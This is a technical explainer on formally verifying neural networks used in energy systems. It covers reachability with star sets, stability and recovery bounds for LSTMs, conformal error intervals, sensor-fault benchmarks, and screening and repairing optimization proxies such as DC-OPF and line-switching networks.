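A reachable set contains every state that a network can be in after a given step. The simplest is a box, but a box loses the relations between its entries. NNV3, a verification tool for MATLAB, uses star sets, which preserve linear relations. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all points

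c + α1·v1 + … + αm·vm, with Pα ≤ q,

where c is a fixed point (not the LSTM's memory), the vectors v are directions, and the inequalities limit how far one can move in each direction. For the first two readings of the slowly drifting meter described earlier, the set is

(50, 52) + α1·(1, 0) + α2·(0, 1),

where α1 and α2 each lie between −1 and 1 and differ by at most 0.5. To multiply this set by a weight matrix, one multiplies the fixed point and the directions and leaves the inequalities alone, so linear steps lose nothing. Curves need a relaxation, and so do products of gates, because multiplying two entries of a star set doesn't usually give another star set.

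NNV has supported recurrent networks with a fixed number of time steps since version 2.0. Version 3 adds support for time-dependent networks whose input length can vary within a stated range. Its listed activation functions include sigmoid and tanh, but its listed layers don't include an LSTM. Support for recurrent networks is still unusual among verifiers. Only three of the 16 tools that Tumlin and colleagues compare have it, including their own.

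### From classes to numbers

All the LSTM proofs described so far are for classifiers. The same methods can bound a numerical output, because a classifier's margin h2 − h1 and a forecast are both linear functions of the last layer's outputs. But a proof about a classifier depends only on the sign of the margin. In the example from Ryou and colleagues, a lower bound of 0.01 proves the classification as well as the true minimum of 0.10 would, because both are positive. If the same quantity were a forecast, the bound would be 0.09 too low, and the forecast's range would be too wide by that amount. High success rates on images therefore don't show that the bounds on a forecast would be narrow enough to use.

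### Guarantees for unlimited time

Many forecasters reset their memory before each window, so bounds over one window cover all their behavior. An LSTM that runs continuously carries its memory forward for months, and unrolling the network covers only a finite number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues show that no algorithm can decide every question about how recurrent agents behave over unlimited time, even with piecewise linear networks, though a proof may still be possible in a particular case.

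One way to bound an LSTM's outputs over any number of time steps is to find an invariant, a set of states that the network can never leave once it is inside. Proving that a set is invariant requires checking only a single time step, to show that every permitted input takes every state in the set to a state in the set. Any bound that holds throughout the set then holds at every time step after the network enters it.

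Consider an LSTM with one unit, an input between −1 and 1, and 0.5x + 0.2h as the value entering every gate and the candidate. The output h is always between −1 and 1, so this value is at most 0.7. The gates are then at most 0.67 and the candidate at most 0.60. If the memory is at most 1.22 in size, the next memory is at most

0.67 × 1.22 + 0.67 × 0.60 = 1.22,

so the memory never leaves this range. Yoshihara, Yamamoto and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI System Resiliency*, tighten the range by repeating the calculation. A memory of at most 1.22 limits h to 0.56, which lowers the limits on the gates and reduces the memory limit to 1.01. Further rounds bring it down to 0.97. The smaller range applies if the memory starts inside it, as it does in the usual case of a memory that starts at zero.

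### Input-to-state stability

Input-to-state stability (ISS) means that bounded inputs keep the state bounded and that the effect of the starting state fades. Bonassi, Terzi and colleagues (2019), in *LSTM Neural Networks*, write it as

size of state at step k ≤ β(size of starting state, k) + γ_u(largest input) + γ_b(size of b_g).

The function β falls to zero as k grows. The functions γ_u and γ_b increase from zero, and b_g is the candidate's bias vector. An LSTM layer with inputs between −1 and 1 has this property if

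(1 + ō)·f̄ < 1 and (1 + ō)·ī·‖U_g‖ < 1,

where ō, f̄ and ī are upper limits on the gates, calculated from their weights, and ‖U_g‖ measures the weights from h to the candidate. An engineer can check this after training or impose it as a constraint during training.

The condition is strict. Each limit is the sigmoid of a non-negative number, so ō is at least 0.5 and the forget gate must stay below 2/3. After 24 hourly steps, the memory would directly retain less than 0.006% of a value, although some information can return through h. The one-unit LSTM above fails the condition, since 1.67 × 0.67 = 1.11, but a later test proves it stable.

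Stability alone also doesn't give a tight range for the output. Bonassi and colleagues expect the range from their formula to be too wide, so they estimate one by sampling instead. They trained an LSTM with five units to predict the pH in a chemical reactor and ran it on 2,964 random input sequences of 2,000 steps. With 99.9999% confidence, at most 1% of sequences from the same distribution produce an output beyond the largest one observed. This guarantee covers a numerical output, but it is statistical, and the worst sequence could be in the remaining 1%. NNV3 has a sampling mode of this kind that works with any architecture.

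### How fast an LSTM recovers

If a meter sends one wildly wrong reading to an LSTM that runs continuously, ISS keeps the LSTM's state bounded but doesn't guarantee that the forecast will return to what it would have been without the reading. Yoshihara and colleagues use incremental stability for that. It requires that if two copies of the same LSTM receive the same inputs from some point on, the difference between their states shrinks to zero.

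For one layer, they bound how the differences in memory and output develop from one step to the next:

(|Δc|, |Δh|) at step t + 1 ≤ A × (|Δc|, |Δh|) at step t.

A is a 2 × 2 matrix that depends only on the weights and the invariant range. If its largest eigenvalue ρ is below 1, the LSTM recovers, and the difference in the forecast after t steps is at most

‖U_y‖·μ·D·ρ^t,

where U_y holds the weights of the final linear layer, D is the largest possible difference between two states in the invariant range, and μ is a correction factor.

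For the one-unit LSTM above, with h itself as the forecast, ρ is 0.826, D is 2.68 and μ is 1.04. The difference is therefore below 0.01 after 30 steps, whatever the disturbance was. With the tighter invariant range, ρ falls to 0.783 and D to 2.17, which shortens the guaranteed recovery time to 23 steps.

The guarantee holds only if the LSTM starts inside the invariant range, every input (including the disturbance) stays within its stated limits, and ρ is below 1 in every layer. The inputs after the disturbance must also be the same as they would have been without it. A forecaster that uses its own predictions as later inputs breaks this condition, because the disturbance can change those predictions. Recovery means that the forecast returns to what it would have been without the disturbance, which may itself be wrong.

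Yoshihara and colleagues tested the bound on 20 one-unit LSTMs with random weights. Twenty rounds of tightening the range lowered ρ by 32% on average and brought it below 1 for all 20 networks, including some for which the original range had given no guarantee. They then trained a 22-unit LSTM to predict the water levels in two connected tanks, with a penalty that pushed ρ towards a chosen value between 0.5 and 0.9. Lower values shortened the recovery time but made the predictions less accurate. Tightening the range helped much less for this network than for the one-unit networks.

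These proofs cover numerical outputs over unlimited time, but the networks are tiny. The method may also suit demand forecasting poorly, because the bound limits the influence of a useful reading from yesterday as much as that of a faulty one. With ρ at 0.783, any difference in the state shrinks to less than 0.3% of its size within 24 hourly steps, so an LSTM with this guarantee can retain almost nothing about the same hour yesterday. To use that information, it would have to receive yesterday's demand again as part of its current input.

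## What can and cannot be proved about a forecast

Bounds on a forecasting model's outputs limit the values it can predict but not how far its predictions are from what later happens, because the later value is in neither the network nor its input.

### Why the error has no proved bound

Known equations determine the correct output for each input to an optimization proxy or to the power-flow networks that Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis verified, but no such equation exists for tomorrow's demand. Suppose the records up to midnight are identical on two occasions, but demand at noon the next day is 80 MW on one and 90 MW on the other. The network receives the same input and returns the same forecast both times, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong by at least 5 MW. The weights don't limit the difference in demand to 10 MW, so no analysis of the network alone can bound the forecast error.

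A proof about a network can bound the forecast's error if it is combined with an assumption about the world. Suppose demand never changes by more than 5 MW in an hour, and a verifier proves that a forecast for one hour ahead is always within 3 MW of the latest reading. The error is then at most 8 MW. For 24 hours ahead, the same assumption lets demand move by 120 MW, so the bound is too loose to be useful. If a power cut removes 30 MW in a minute, the assumption is false and the 8 MW bound no longer holds, although the proof about the network is still correct.

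A proof can limit part of the error in a solar forecast, because the main input is often a weather forecast and a formula can convert weather into power. Suppose a verifier proves that a network stays within 2 MW of the formula for all weather in the domain. If the formula gives 50 MW for each kilowatt of sunlight per square metre, an error of 0.1 kilowatts per square metre in the weather forecast adds up to 5 MW of error. The total error is then at most 7 MW if the formula describes the plant correctly, but only the 2 MW limit is proved.

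### Properties that hold for every input

A verifier can still rule out forecasts that make no physical or logical sense. In the table, f_k is the forecast for hour k:

| Property | Condition | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Physical capacity | f_k ≤ capacity | Whole domain |
| No negative demand | f_k ≥ 0 | Whole domain |
| No solar output at night | f_k = 0 | Inputs for which the sun is down in hour k |
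| Limited change between steps | \|f_{k+1} − f_k\| ≤ R | Whole domain |
| Ordered quantiles | q10 ≤ q50 ≤ q90 | Whole domain |
| Limited response to a faulty sensor | \|f_k(x′) − f_k(x)\| ≤ D | Pairs of windows that differ only in the faulty readings |

The quantile q10 is a value that demand should fall below on 10% of days. A forecast with q10 at 70 MW and q50 at 68 MW is inconsistent. Proving that the quantiles are in order rules this out, but does not show that demand falls below q10 on 10% of days.

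Each condition has to be true of the system it describes. Net demand in a district with many rooftop solar panels can be negative at noon, so correct forecasts for that district would violate the second property. The night property requires the model to have an input such as the time or the sun's position, because "night" has to be defined as a set of inputs.

Developers can build some of these properties into the network. A final max(0, ·) rules out negative forecasts, and adding non-negative steps to q10 keeps the quantiles in order. Properties built in this way don't need a verifier, but enforcing them doesn't fix the underlying error. For example, max(0, ·) changes a raw output of −40 MW to 0 MW, which may be just as wrong.

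A load forecaster that always returned 50 MW would satisfy every condition in the table that applies to load. Violating these conditions can justify rejecting a forecaster, but satisfying them is not evidence that it is accurate.

### Two queries for a load forecaster

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) gives a standard form for verification questions. A verifier finds the minimum of c·f(x) over the input set, or a lower bound on it, and checks that the result is above a threshold γ. The vector c selects the outputs of interest.

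Consider a forecaster that reads the last 24 hourly demands, x_1 to x_24, and predicts the next 24. The grid connection can carry 120 MW. This query looks for a forecast outside the physical limits:

```
find x_1, ..., x_24 such that
    40 <= x_t <= 110           for t = 1, ..., 24
    |x_(t+1) - x_t| <= 8       for t = 1, ..., 23
and, for at least one hour k from 1 to 24,
    f_k(x) < 0  or  f_k(x) > 120
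```

If no such window exists, every forecast over the domain is between 0 and 120 MW. Checking this in the standard form takes 48 minimisations. For the lower limit in hour k, c is 1 at that hour and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0. For the upper limit, c is −1 at that hour and 0 elsewhere, and γ is −120. The form requires the minimum to be strictly above γ, so a network that ends in a ReLU and returns exactly 0 would fail. Setting γ slightly below zero for the lower limit avoids this.

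The other query concerns a meter that sends a wrong latest reading r, anywhere in its range of 0 to 150 MW:

```
find x_1, ..., x_24 and r such that
    40 <= x_t <= 110           for t = 1, ..., 24
    |x_(t+1) - x_t| <= 8       for t = 1, ..., 23
    0 <= r <= 150
    x' = (x_1, ..., x_23, r)
and, for at least one hour k from 1 to 24,
    |f_k(x') - f_k(x)| > 10
```

This query needs two copies of the network and has 25 unknown inputs. The limit of 8 MW per hour applies only to x, the true demand. If it also applied to x′, the query would leave out most of the faults it is meant to cover.

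### Proofs for a battery and a jet engine

*Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis* (Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson, 2023) verifies two networks that monitor equipment. One estimates how full a battery is from five features, including voltage, current and temperature. The other predicts the remaining life of a simulated jet engine from 17 features. Both are convolutional networks, which slide a small set of weights along the series and have no gates or memory.

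Pal and colleagues checked 100 consecutive windows of 30 time steps for each network. They used four types of bounded noise, which affected either one feature or all features, at either the last time step or all 30. For each window, they used star sets to compute a range that contains every output the noise could cause. They counted the window as robust if the whole range was within 5% of the recorded battery charge, or within 10 of the recorded remaining life.

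For the battery, all 100 windows were robust when noise of up to 10% of the mean affected one randomly chosen feature. When noise affected all five features, every window was robust at 1% noise and none was at 2.5%. The failures must therefore come mostly from the other four features or from the combined effect of noise in all five.

Pal and colleagues also report the percentage of each computed range that lies inside the allowed band. If the range is 48% to 58% and the band is 45% to 55%, the overlap is 70%. With noise in all five features, the average overlap was 74% at 2.5% noise and 36% at 5%. These figures are not probabilities of an acceptable estimate, because the relaxation may add values to the range that the network cannot produce.

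At these noise levels, the results were the same to two decimals whether the noise affected all 30 time steps or only the last. At 2.5% noise, the calculation for all 30 steps took 59 seconds per window, compared with 0.8 seconds for the last step alone. Pal and colleagues suggest that noise at the final step has the most influence. The close agreement suggests that the 29 earlier readings barely affect the estimate, which a developer would want to know about a network designed to use them.

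For the engine, only 13 of the 100 windows were robust when the noise affected one feature at the last time step, and that number stayed at 13 as the noise increased. Noise therefore can't explain most of the failures. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that the network follows the true remaining life poorly, so many predictions were probably outside the band even without noise. With noise in one feature at every step, the number fell from 13 to 8. Their text gives the noise levels as 0.1%, 0.5% and 1%, but their table lists 1%, 2.5% and 5%, so it is unclear how much noise these proofs allow. Pal and colleagues left out noise in all 17 features at all time steps because the calculation was too slow.

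They also wanted to show that the predicted life only falls as the engine wears out, and fitted a straight line to successive bounds as evidence. A falling line doesn't prove this, because values can have a falling trend line and still rise at some point, as 100, 90, 95 and 80 do.

These proofs bound the forecast error because each window has a recorded outcome to compare the forecast with. They can't extend to future forecasts, which have no recorded outcome to draw the band around. The percentage over 100 windows counts only local guarantees, although Pal and colleagues describe it as a measure of global robustness.

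### Energy forecasters

Two searches of the arXiv preprint archive, one for load forecasters and one for wind and solar forecasters, found no formal verification of an energy forecaster. The searches did not cover heat demand or work that is not on arXiv, so such a study may exist.

The closest result was a guarantee for general time series in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies forecasters that predict a probability distribution instead of a single value. It uses randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the input many times and combines the resulting forecasts. The guarantee limits how far the predicted distribution can move when someone alters the input in certain ways. As in the faulty-meter query, it does not limit the forecast's error.

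### Intervals from past errors

Conformal prediction gives an interval for the error itself, with a stated probability. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, set out the method. A developer runs the finished forecaster on K days that it did not see in training and records one error for each day, such as the largest of its 24 hourly errors. For an interval that may fail with probability δ, the developer sorts the errors from smallest to largest and takes number

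p = (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

With 99 days and δ = 10%, p is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 6 MW, demand on a new day has at least a 90% chance of staying within 6 MW of the forecast in all 24 hours. This is because, if the new day is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

The method works with any network, including an LSTM too large for a verifier. But an interval with a higher probability needs more data, at least 99 days for 99% and 999 days for 99.9%. With fewer days, p is larger than K and the interval is infinitely wide.

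The guarantee assumes that the days are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Electricity demand doesn't fit this assumption well, since heatwaves last several days and errors in July may be a poor guide to errors in January. The probability is also an average over all days. Intervals that contained the actual demand on every ordinary day but missed it on every stormy day and holiday could still reach 90% if stormy days and holidays made up a tenth of the year.

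The sampling mode that Tumlin and colleagues built into NNV3 also uses conformal methods, but it bounds a network's outputs without comparing them with the real outcome, so its bounds are not error intervals.

### When the data shift

Suppose thousands of homes install heat pumps, and a model trained on older data now forecasts 8 MW too low on every cold evening. The 6 MW interval then misses the actual load on all of those days instead of one day in ten. A proof that the forecast stays between 0 and 120 MW is still correct, but it doesn't help the operator predict the evening peak.

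| | Proof over a domain | Conformal interval |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | The network's outputs | The forecast's error on a new day |
| Exceptions | None inside the domain | A share δ of days |
| What it assumes | The input is in the domain | The new day is exchangeable with the calibration days |
| After a shift in the data | Still true, but more inputs may fall outside the domain | The stated probability may no longer hold |
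| After retraining | Needs a new proof | Needs new calibration |

A program can check whether a window is in the domain before anyone uses the forecast, but it can detect a failing interval only by comparing forecasts with actual demand, after the first failures have happened.

### Combining a proof with an interval

The two methods complement each other when a sensor fails. Let x be the window that a working meter would have recorded, x′ the window with a faulty latest reading and y the actual demand in some hour. Then

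|y − f(x′)| ≤ |y − f(x)| + |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 6 + 10 = 16 MW

with a probability of at least 90%. The 6 MW comes from conformal prediction on fault-free days, and the 10 MW from a proof that answers the faulty-meter query. The result covers any fault in the latest reading within the stated range, even one that never occurred in the calibration data. If up to 2% of true windows fall outside the domain, the probability is still at least 88%.

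A conformal interval can also serve as the input domain for an optimization proxy. If the interval contains the actual loads with 90% probability, and a verifier proves that the proxy respects every limit for all loads in the interval, the dispatch will respect them with at least 90% probability. This interval is much smaller than the full operating range, so the verifier's bounds should be tighter. But the interval must cover all the loads at once, and the operator needs a new proof for each day's forecast unless one proof covers the full range.

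### Sampling realistic faults

Benchmarks measure how much a forecast's accuracy falls when its inputs are wrong. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, test eight simulated faults, such as drift, noise, frozen readings and missing data. Their four datasets cover air quality, a wind turbine's power output, an electricity transformer and road traffic. They corrupt the input window but not the actual outcome, then divide the mean squared error with the fault by the error without it.

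For the wind turbine, the forecasters read 96 hours of data from 65 channels and predict the next six hours of power. ModernTCN and DLinear were slightly more accurate than a GRU (a gated recurrent network simpler than an LSTM) on clean data, but the GRU had the lowest error under sensor faults. An operator who chose the forecaster with the best score on clean data would therefore have had larger errors when a sensor failed.

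Training methods meant to improve robustness helped only in some cases. Training on adversarial inputs lowered the relative loss of accuracy for the wind turbine and air quality forecasts but raised it for the traffic forecasts.

The benchmark's "worst-scenario" score is the highest of eight scenario averages, each taken over many windows and fault severities, so it is not a proven worst case. If 100 windows had the same error without a fault, and the fault multiplied one window's error by 101 and left the rest unchanged, the score would be only 2. Windmann and colleagues write that their scores "cannot certify safety or determine operating limits", and they recommend validation against recorded faults from the actual system.

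The scenarios are still useful for writing queries. The faulty-meter query already describes a spike in the latest reading. The linear constraint x′_t = x_s for every later hour t describes a meter that freezes after hour s. Random noise needs a cutoff first, because the benchmark draws it from a normal distribution, which has no maximum.

*Robustness of Deep Learning Models for PV Power Forecasting* (2026) reports similar tests for solar forecasters, using errors in the weather forecast instead of sensor faults. The study uses simulated solar output and selected representative error patterns, and leaves a full analysis of possible errors to future work. A proof would cover every error in a stated set, but it could bound only how much the forecast changes.

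### What GeoCert certifies

In *GeoCert*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) claim to turn forecasting into "formally verified inference". Their network forecasts electricity use, solar power, weather, traffic and exchange rates, and issues a certificate with each forecast. It represents each series in hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with distance.

Their definition of certification is a worst-case guarantee. For every input x and every change δx up to a size ρ, the forecast must have no constraint violation:

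C(f(x + δx)) = 0.

The certificate the program computes is much weaker. It is a flag that equals 1 if a single forecast has a weighted violation below 0.1 and its "geometric proof", a path in hyperbolic space, is within 0.02 of the valid region. The program doesn't search the inputs around x, so the flag applies only to x.

The constraints also differ from the physical properties in the table above. Three of the eight compare the forecast with a target, which appears to be the values recorded later. They measure how far the forecast is from the target and compare the direction of change, mean and spread of the two. Nobody can calculate these for a live forecast. The other five check statistical patterns, such as a smooth start and typical autocorrelation, against thresholds from the training data. None of the eight forbids negative demand, solar output at night or a forecast above capacity.

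A forecast can also break a constraint and pass, because the flag depends on a weighted sum. The direction constraint has a weight of 0.12 and requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the changes in the forecast and those in the target. A forecast with a similarity of −0.3 tends to move in the opposite direction to the target, but its shortfall of 0.8 adds only 0.12 × 0.8 = 0.096 to the violation. If it met the other constraints, its total violation would be under the limit of 0.1.

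The certification rate reported in the main comparison is the share of test forecasts whose violation is within the tolerance, so it is a test-set score. It was 92.4% for 96-hour forecasts of electricity use. The averages over several forecast lengths were 96.0% for traffic, 69.1% for weather, 59.3% for solar power and 50.3% for exchange rates. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write that the method keeps "certified validity across all test sequences".

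They also give a theorem meant to guarantee soundness. Its proof bounds the violation by the distance between the forecast and the target, then replaces that distance with a small constant and a correction term. The proof doesn't show that the forecast will be that close to the target. It assumes the forecast is accurate, which no one can establish in advance.

The comparison with α-CROWN doesn't support the claim either. Zhang and colleagues list a forecasting error and a number of training rounds for α-CROWN, although it bounds a network's outputs and makes no forecasts. The certification rate they give it is again the share of test forecasts that meet the constraints.

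A check on each forecast could still be useful if an operator replaced the three target constraints with physical limits. The program could then reject a forecast above capacity without using a verifier. Unlike Klamkin and colleagues' check on each dispatch, this check could not limit the error, so a forecast could pass and still be far from the actual value.

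## Screening a model for infeasible outputs before it is tested

Methods of checking a newly trained network differ greatly in cost and risk. Verification comes directly after training because it needs only a computer and the model's files. The developer can then test the network in simulation, next in a laboratory and finally on live equipment. If a verifier finds loads for which the network assigns 120 MW to a 100 MW generator, the developer can correct the network before anyone connects it to a real machine. *Closing the Loop* (2022), a paper on trustworthy machine learning for power systems, argues that models should meet strong verification standards before anyone uses them to operate a grid.

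A model that passes still needs the later tests, because a proof covers only the properties in the query. For example, the proofs by Giraud and colleagues for their power networks don't cover the voltages at buses without a generator. A simulation can check those voltages for thousands of loads, and a laboratory test can show what happens when a measurement arrives late or a generator responds slowly.

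### What to settle before the verifier runs

The verifier needs the network's weights, an input domain, the constraints and a tolerance.

The network that is verified has to have the same weights as the one that will be used. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis set 80% of a classifier's weights to zero, which made verification much faster. Of the 1,174 unsafe operating points in the test set, the original network classified 11 as safe and the sparse one classified 15 as safe. If a developer verified the sparse network but installed the original because it makes fewer mistakes, the proof would not apply to the installed network.

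The constraints have to be formulas that a verifier can handle over the whole domain. *Closing the Loop* describes a network that predicts how well oscillations die out around a planned wind power hub in the North Sea. The correct answer depends on the worst of many possible faults, and according to the paper, this calculation is too complex to allow a global guarantee on the network's error. A verifier could still prove that the predictions stay in a plausible range, but the developer would have to estimate the error from samples.

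The tolerance is the largest violation the operator can accept, for instance 2 MW for a generator with a little spare capacity. The developer should write it down before seeing any results. Otherwise, a developer who sees a proved bound of 2.6 MW may be tempted to raise the tolerance to 3 MW so that the model passes.

### From a result to a decision

A verifier that measures the worst case returns the largest violation it found at a concrete input and the upper bound it proved. With a tolerance of 2 MW, the decision could go three ways:

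| Largest violation found | Proved upper bound | Result | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 MW | 1.6 MW | Proof within the tolerance | Simulation |
| 6 MW | 9 MW | Counterexample | Replay the input |
| 0.5 MW | 9 MW | Unknown | More computing time or a smaller domain |

The network passes if its violation is bounded at 1.6 MW, even though it exceeds the limit by 0.5 MW for some input, because the operator has already accepted violations of up to 2 MW.

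To replay a counterexample, the developer runs the network on the counterexample's loads with the software that will be used in operation. If the 6 MW violation doesn't appear, the verifier's version of the network differs from the real one. The developer has to find the difference and repeat the verification, since it could also produce a false proof.

If the violation appears, an engineer checks whether the loads could occur. Two districts behind a single 150 MW transformer, for example, can't draw 60 and 100 MW at the same time. The engineer then adds d1 + d2 ≤ 150 to the domain and reruns the whole query, because other counterexamples may remain. If no physical limit rules out the loads, the counterexample counts as realistic, even if no such day is on record. The developer then has to retrain, repair or reject the network.

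A classifier's counterexamples need one more check, because a correct label can violate the property. Suppose an operating point is 1 MW from the edge of the safe region, and the property requires the label "safe" everywhere within 2 MW of it. A network that correctly changes its label to "unsafe" at the edge violates this property. Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis therefore use conventional security analysis to determine the true status of each suspected counterexample, and count it as an error only if the network's label is wrong.

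An "unknown" result, such as a timeout, never counts as a pass, because counting it as one would favour networks that are harder to analyse. More computing time may settle the question. The developer can also split the domain, for example into total loads below and above 80% of the maximum, which takes one linear inequality for each part. The property holds for the whole domain if the verifier proves it for both parts. If only the lower part passes, the network may be used only there.

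Klamkin and colleagues consider worst-case screening too pessimistic, which is a good reason to try a repair before rejecting a network.

### Adding counterexamples to the training data

For an optimization proxy, a solver can compute the correct dispatch for the loads in the counterexample. The developer then adds the loads and that dispatch to the training data and retrains the network.

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis did this with a classifier for a nine-bus grid and report that both its accuracy and its robustness improved. They took the additional examples only from searches around training samples. Examples from searches around test samples would have leaked information about the test set into training, making it unusable for measuring how the network performs on unseen data.

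Their classifier has only four inputs. With 99 loads, the domain is far larger, and a network retrained on one counterexample may break the same limit at a nearby point. Adding several solved examples around the counterexample should help, but the retrained network still needs a new proof. If the worst violation hardly falls after a few rounds of retraining, the developer can train with a penalty on the worst-case violation or reject the network.

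A forecasting model is harder to repair by training on counterexamples. Each counterexample is a sequence of demand values that may never have occurred, so the developer may have no record of subsequent demand to use as a training target. The developer can then only penalize the impossible forecast or restrict the output directly.

### Restricting use to the verified domain

Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis also suggest using a network only for inputs where its results are provably correct. Before running the network, a program checks whether the input is inside this domain, which takes only one comparison for each inequality that defines the domain. Inputs outside the domain go to a conventional solver.

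This repair doesn't change the network, so an existing proof remains valid. But loads tend to leave the domain on unusual days, when the operator may have the least time to wait for a solver. A simulation can estimate how often loads would leave the domain. If a fifth of simulated days fell outside it, the network might not be worth installing.

### Clamping and projection

*ENFORCE* (2025), a paper on networks with built-in constraints, points out that penalties in the training loss discourage violations but can't guarantee that none remain. Clamping guarantees that a single output stays within its range by replacing any value above the maximum with the maximum and any value below the minimum with the minimum. A sigmoid scaled to the generator's range also keeps the output within its limits, but approaches those limits gradually.

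Clamping one generator can move the violation somewhere else. Take three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines. Generator 1 is at bus 1, generator 2 and a load of 150 MW are at bus 2, and the slack generator is at bus 3. The other two lines have ample capacity. The table gives all values in megawatts:

| | Limit | Predicted | Clamped | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 100 | 120 | 100 | 100 |
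| Generator 2 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Slack generator | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| Line from bus 3 to bus 2 | 55 | 53.3 | 60 | 53.3 |

The network's output for generator 1 is 120 MW, which is 20 MW above the generator's limit. Clamping it to 100 MW removes this violation but causes two others. The slack generator has to supply the missing 20 MW, which puts it 10 MW above its own limit. This extra power enters the grid at bus 3, and part of it flows directly to the load at bus 2, which overloads the line between the two buses by 5 MW.

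Clamping is piecewise linear, so the developer can add it to the network as a few ReLUs and verify the two together. The query then has to include the slack generator and the lines, because a query about generator 1 alone would always pass.

Projection replaces the prediction with the closest dispatch that satisfies every constraint. In the example, it also raises generator 2 to 20 MW, which brings the slack generator and the line back within their limits. The closest dispatch isn't necessarily the cheapest. If the slack generator costs more to run than generator 2, setting generator 2 to 40 MW would be cheaper.

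Projection usually means solving a small optimization problem for every prediction, which uses up some of the time the network saves. It also fails if no dispatch can serve the loads. According to *ENFORCE*, existing correction layers handle linear relations between inputs and outputs, or convex regions. The limits in DC-OPF fit this description but those in AC-OPF don't, so a projection for AC-OPF needs a method for nonlinear constraints, which *ENFORCE* aims to provide.

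### How large a correction can get

In the example, projection moves generator 1 by 20 MW and generator 2 by 10 MW, a straight-line distance of √(20² + 10²) = 22.4 MW. An operator would want to know how large this correction can get. *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, the 2026 poster from the University of Vermont, looks for the loads that require the largest one:

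maximise, over all loads in the domain, the smallest distance from the network's prediction to a feasible dispatch.

This is a bilevel problem, like the search for the worst extra cost. The poster replaces the inner minimisation with its dual, a maximisation with the same optimal value. Both levels are then maximisations, so a solver can treat them as one problem. The prices in Klamkin and colleagues' check on each dispatch are also based on duality.

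If no dispatch can serve the chosen loads, the dual is unbounded, so the solver could report an infinite correction for loads that the grid can't supply anyway. The poster adds the original constraints back into the problem to guard against this.

Gurobi solves the combined problem by branch and bound, so even an unfinished search gives a valid upper bound on the correction. So far, it has found the exact answer only for the 3-bus and 14-bus grids. The additional bounds from α-CROWN saved computing time only on the 14-bus grid.

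### Load shedding by a network that switches lines

A similar reformulation gives a much weaker result in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching* (Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues, 2025). When wildfire danger is high, a grid operator may switch off power lines that could start a fire. This can force the operator to disconnect customers, which is called load shedding. Finding the best lines to switch off took a solver more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, so the researchers trained neural networks to predict them.

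The inputs are the loads, the fire risk of the lines and a setting for how much the operator values low risk over serving customers. The network returns a number between 0 and 1 for each line, and a line stays on if its number is at least 0.5. The operator then adjusts the generators to shed as little load as possible. The question is what is the most load shedding that could remain if every load can vary by up to 25% in either direction.

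Chevalier and colleagues searched for that case by replacing the AC power-flow equations with a convex relaxation and taking the dual of the generator adjustment. They then used IPOPT, a solver that improves a solution step by step until no small change makes it better. The search took 1 to 31 seconds, even for networks with almost ten million weights and biases.

They tested four networks on each of three grids and compared the search with the worst of 100 random inputs. During the search, lines can be partly on. Afterwards, the program rounds each line to on or off. The table shows how many times as much load shedding the search found:

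| Buses | Lines partly on | Lines on or off |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.1 to 3.5 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| 24 | 4.9 to 12.1 | 2.6 to 3.6 |
| 118 | 1.8 to 2.7 | 1.2 to 1.4 |

The search found more load shedding than the samples did for all 12 networks, but its advantage was much smaller for real switching decisions (right-hand column). The comparison may also favour the search on the 118-bus grid, because Chevalier and colleagues discarded random inputs that led the largest networks to switch off so many lines that the next calculation failed. They attribute these failures to the way the model represents the grid, but the discarded inputs could also be among the worst.

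### Why the load-shedding result is only a lower bound

The calculated worst case can be too low for two reasons. Suppose the true worst case is 40 MW of load shedding. The relaxation allows some physically impossible power flows, so the calculated load shedding at any input is never more than the real amount, and at the worst input it might be 39 MW. The search may also stop at a different input, where no small change increases the load shedding, and report 30 MW.

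A result of 30 MW therefore proves that the worst case is at least 30 MW. The network fails if the tolerance is 20 MW, but the result is "unknown" if the tolerance is 35 MW, because an input with more than 35 MW of load shedding could still exist. The method can't pass a model without an upper bound, which Chevalier and colleagues plan to get by adding relaxations of the network itself.

Relaxing the power-flow equations seems to matter less than the inputs that the search missed. After rounding the lines, Chevalier and colleagues recalculated the load shedding at the inputs they had found, using both the relaxed and the full equations, and the results differed by at most about 3%. This comparison doesn't measure how much worse the load shedding might be at other inputs.

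An engineer would also have to judge whether these inputs are realistic. For the largest network on the 14-bus grid, the search raised most active loads to their maximum and lowered most reactive loads to their minimum. Chevalier and colleagues suggest that low reactive demand led the network to switch off more lines. At these extremes, the ratio of reactive to active power is only 60% of its normal value, and many customers would have to change in this way at once to produce it.

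Even when the input is realistic, the network may not have made a mistake, because the best possible switching decision might also shed a lot of load for that input, especially if the operator has asked for low fire risk. To find out, a developer would have to solve the original switching problem for that input once, which could take more than 15 hours on the 118-bus grid.

### The AI-EFFECT testing facility

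AI-EFFECT is an EU-funded project to build a facility where energy companies can test AI tools. EPRI Europe coordinates the project, and its project page lists 19 participating organizations and a duration of October 2024 to September 2027. Futurium, a European Commission website, lists EnerTEF and EnergyGuard as the two other EU projects of this kind.

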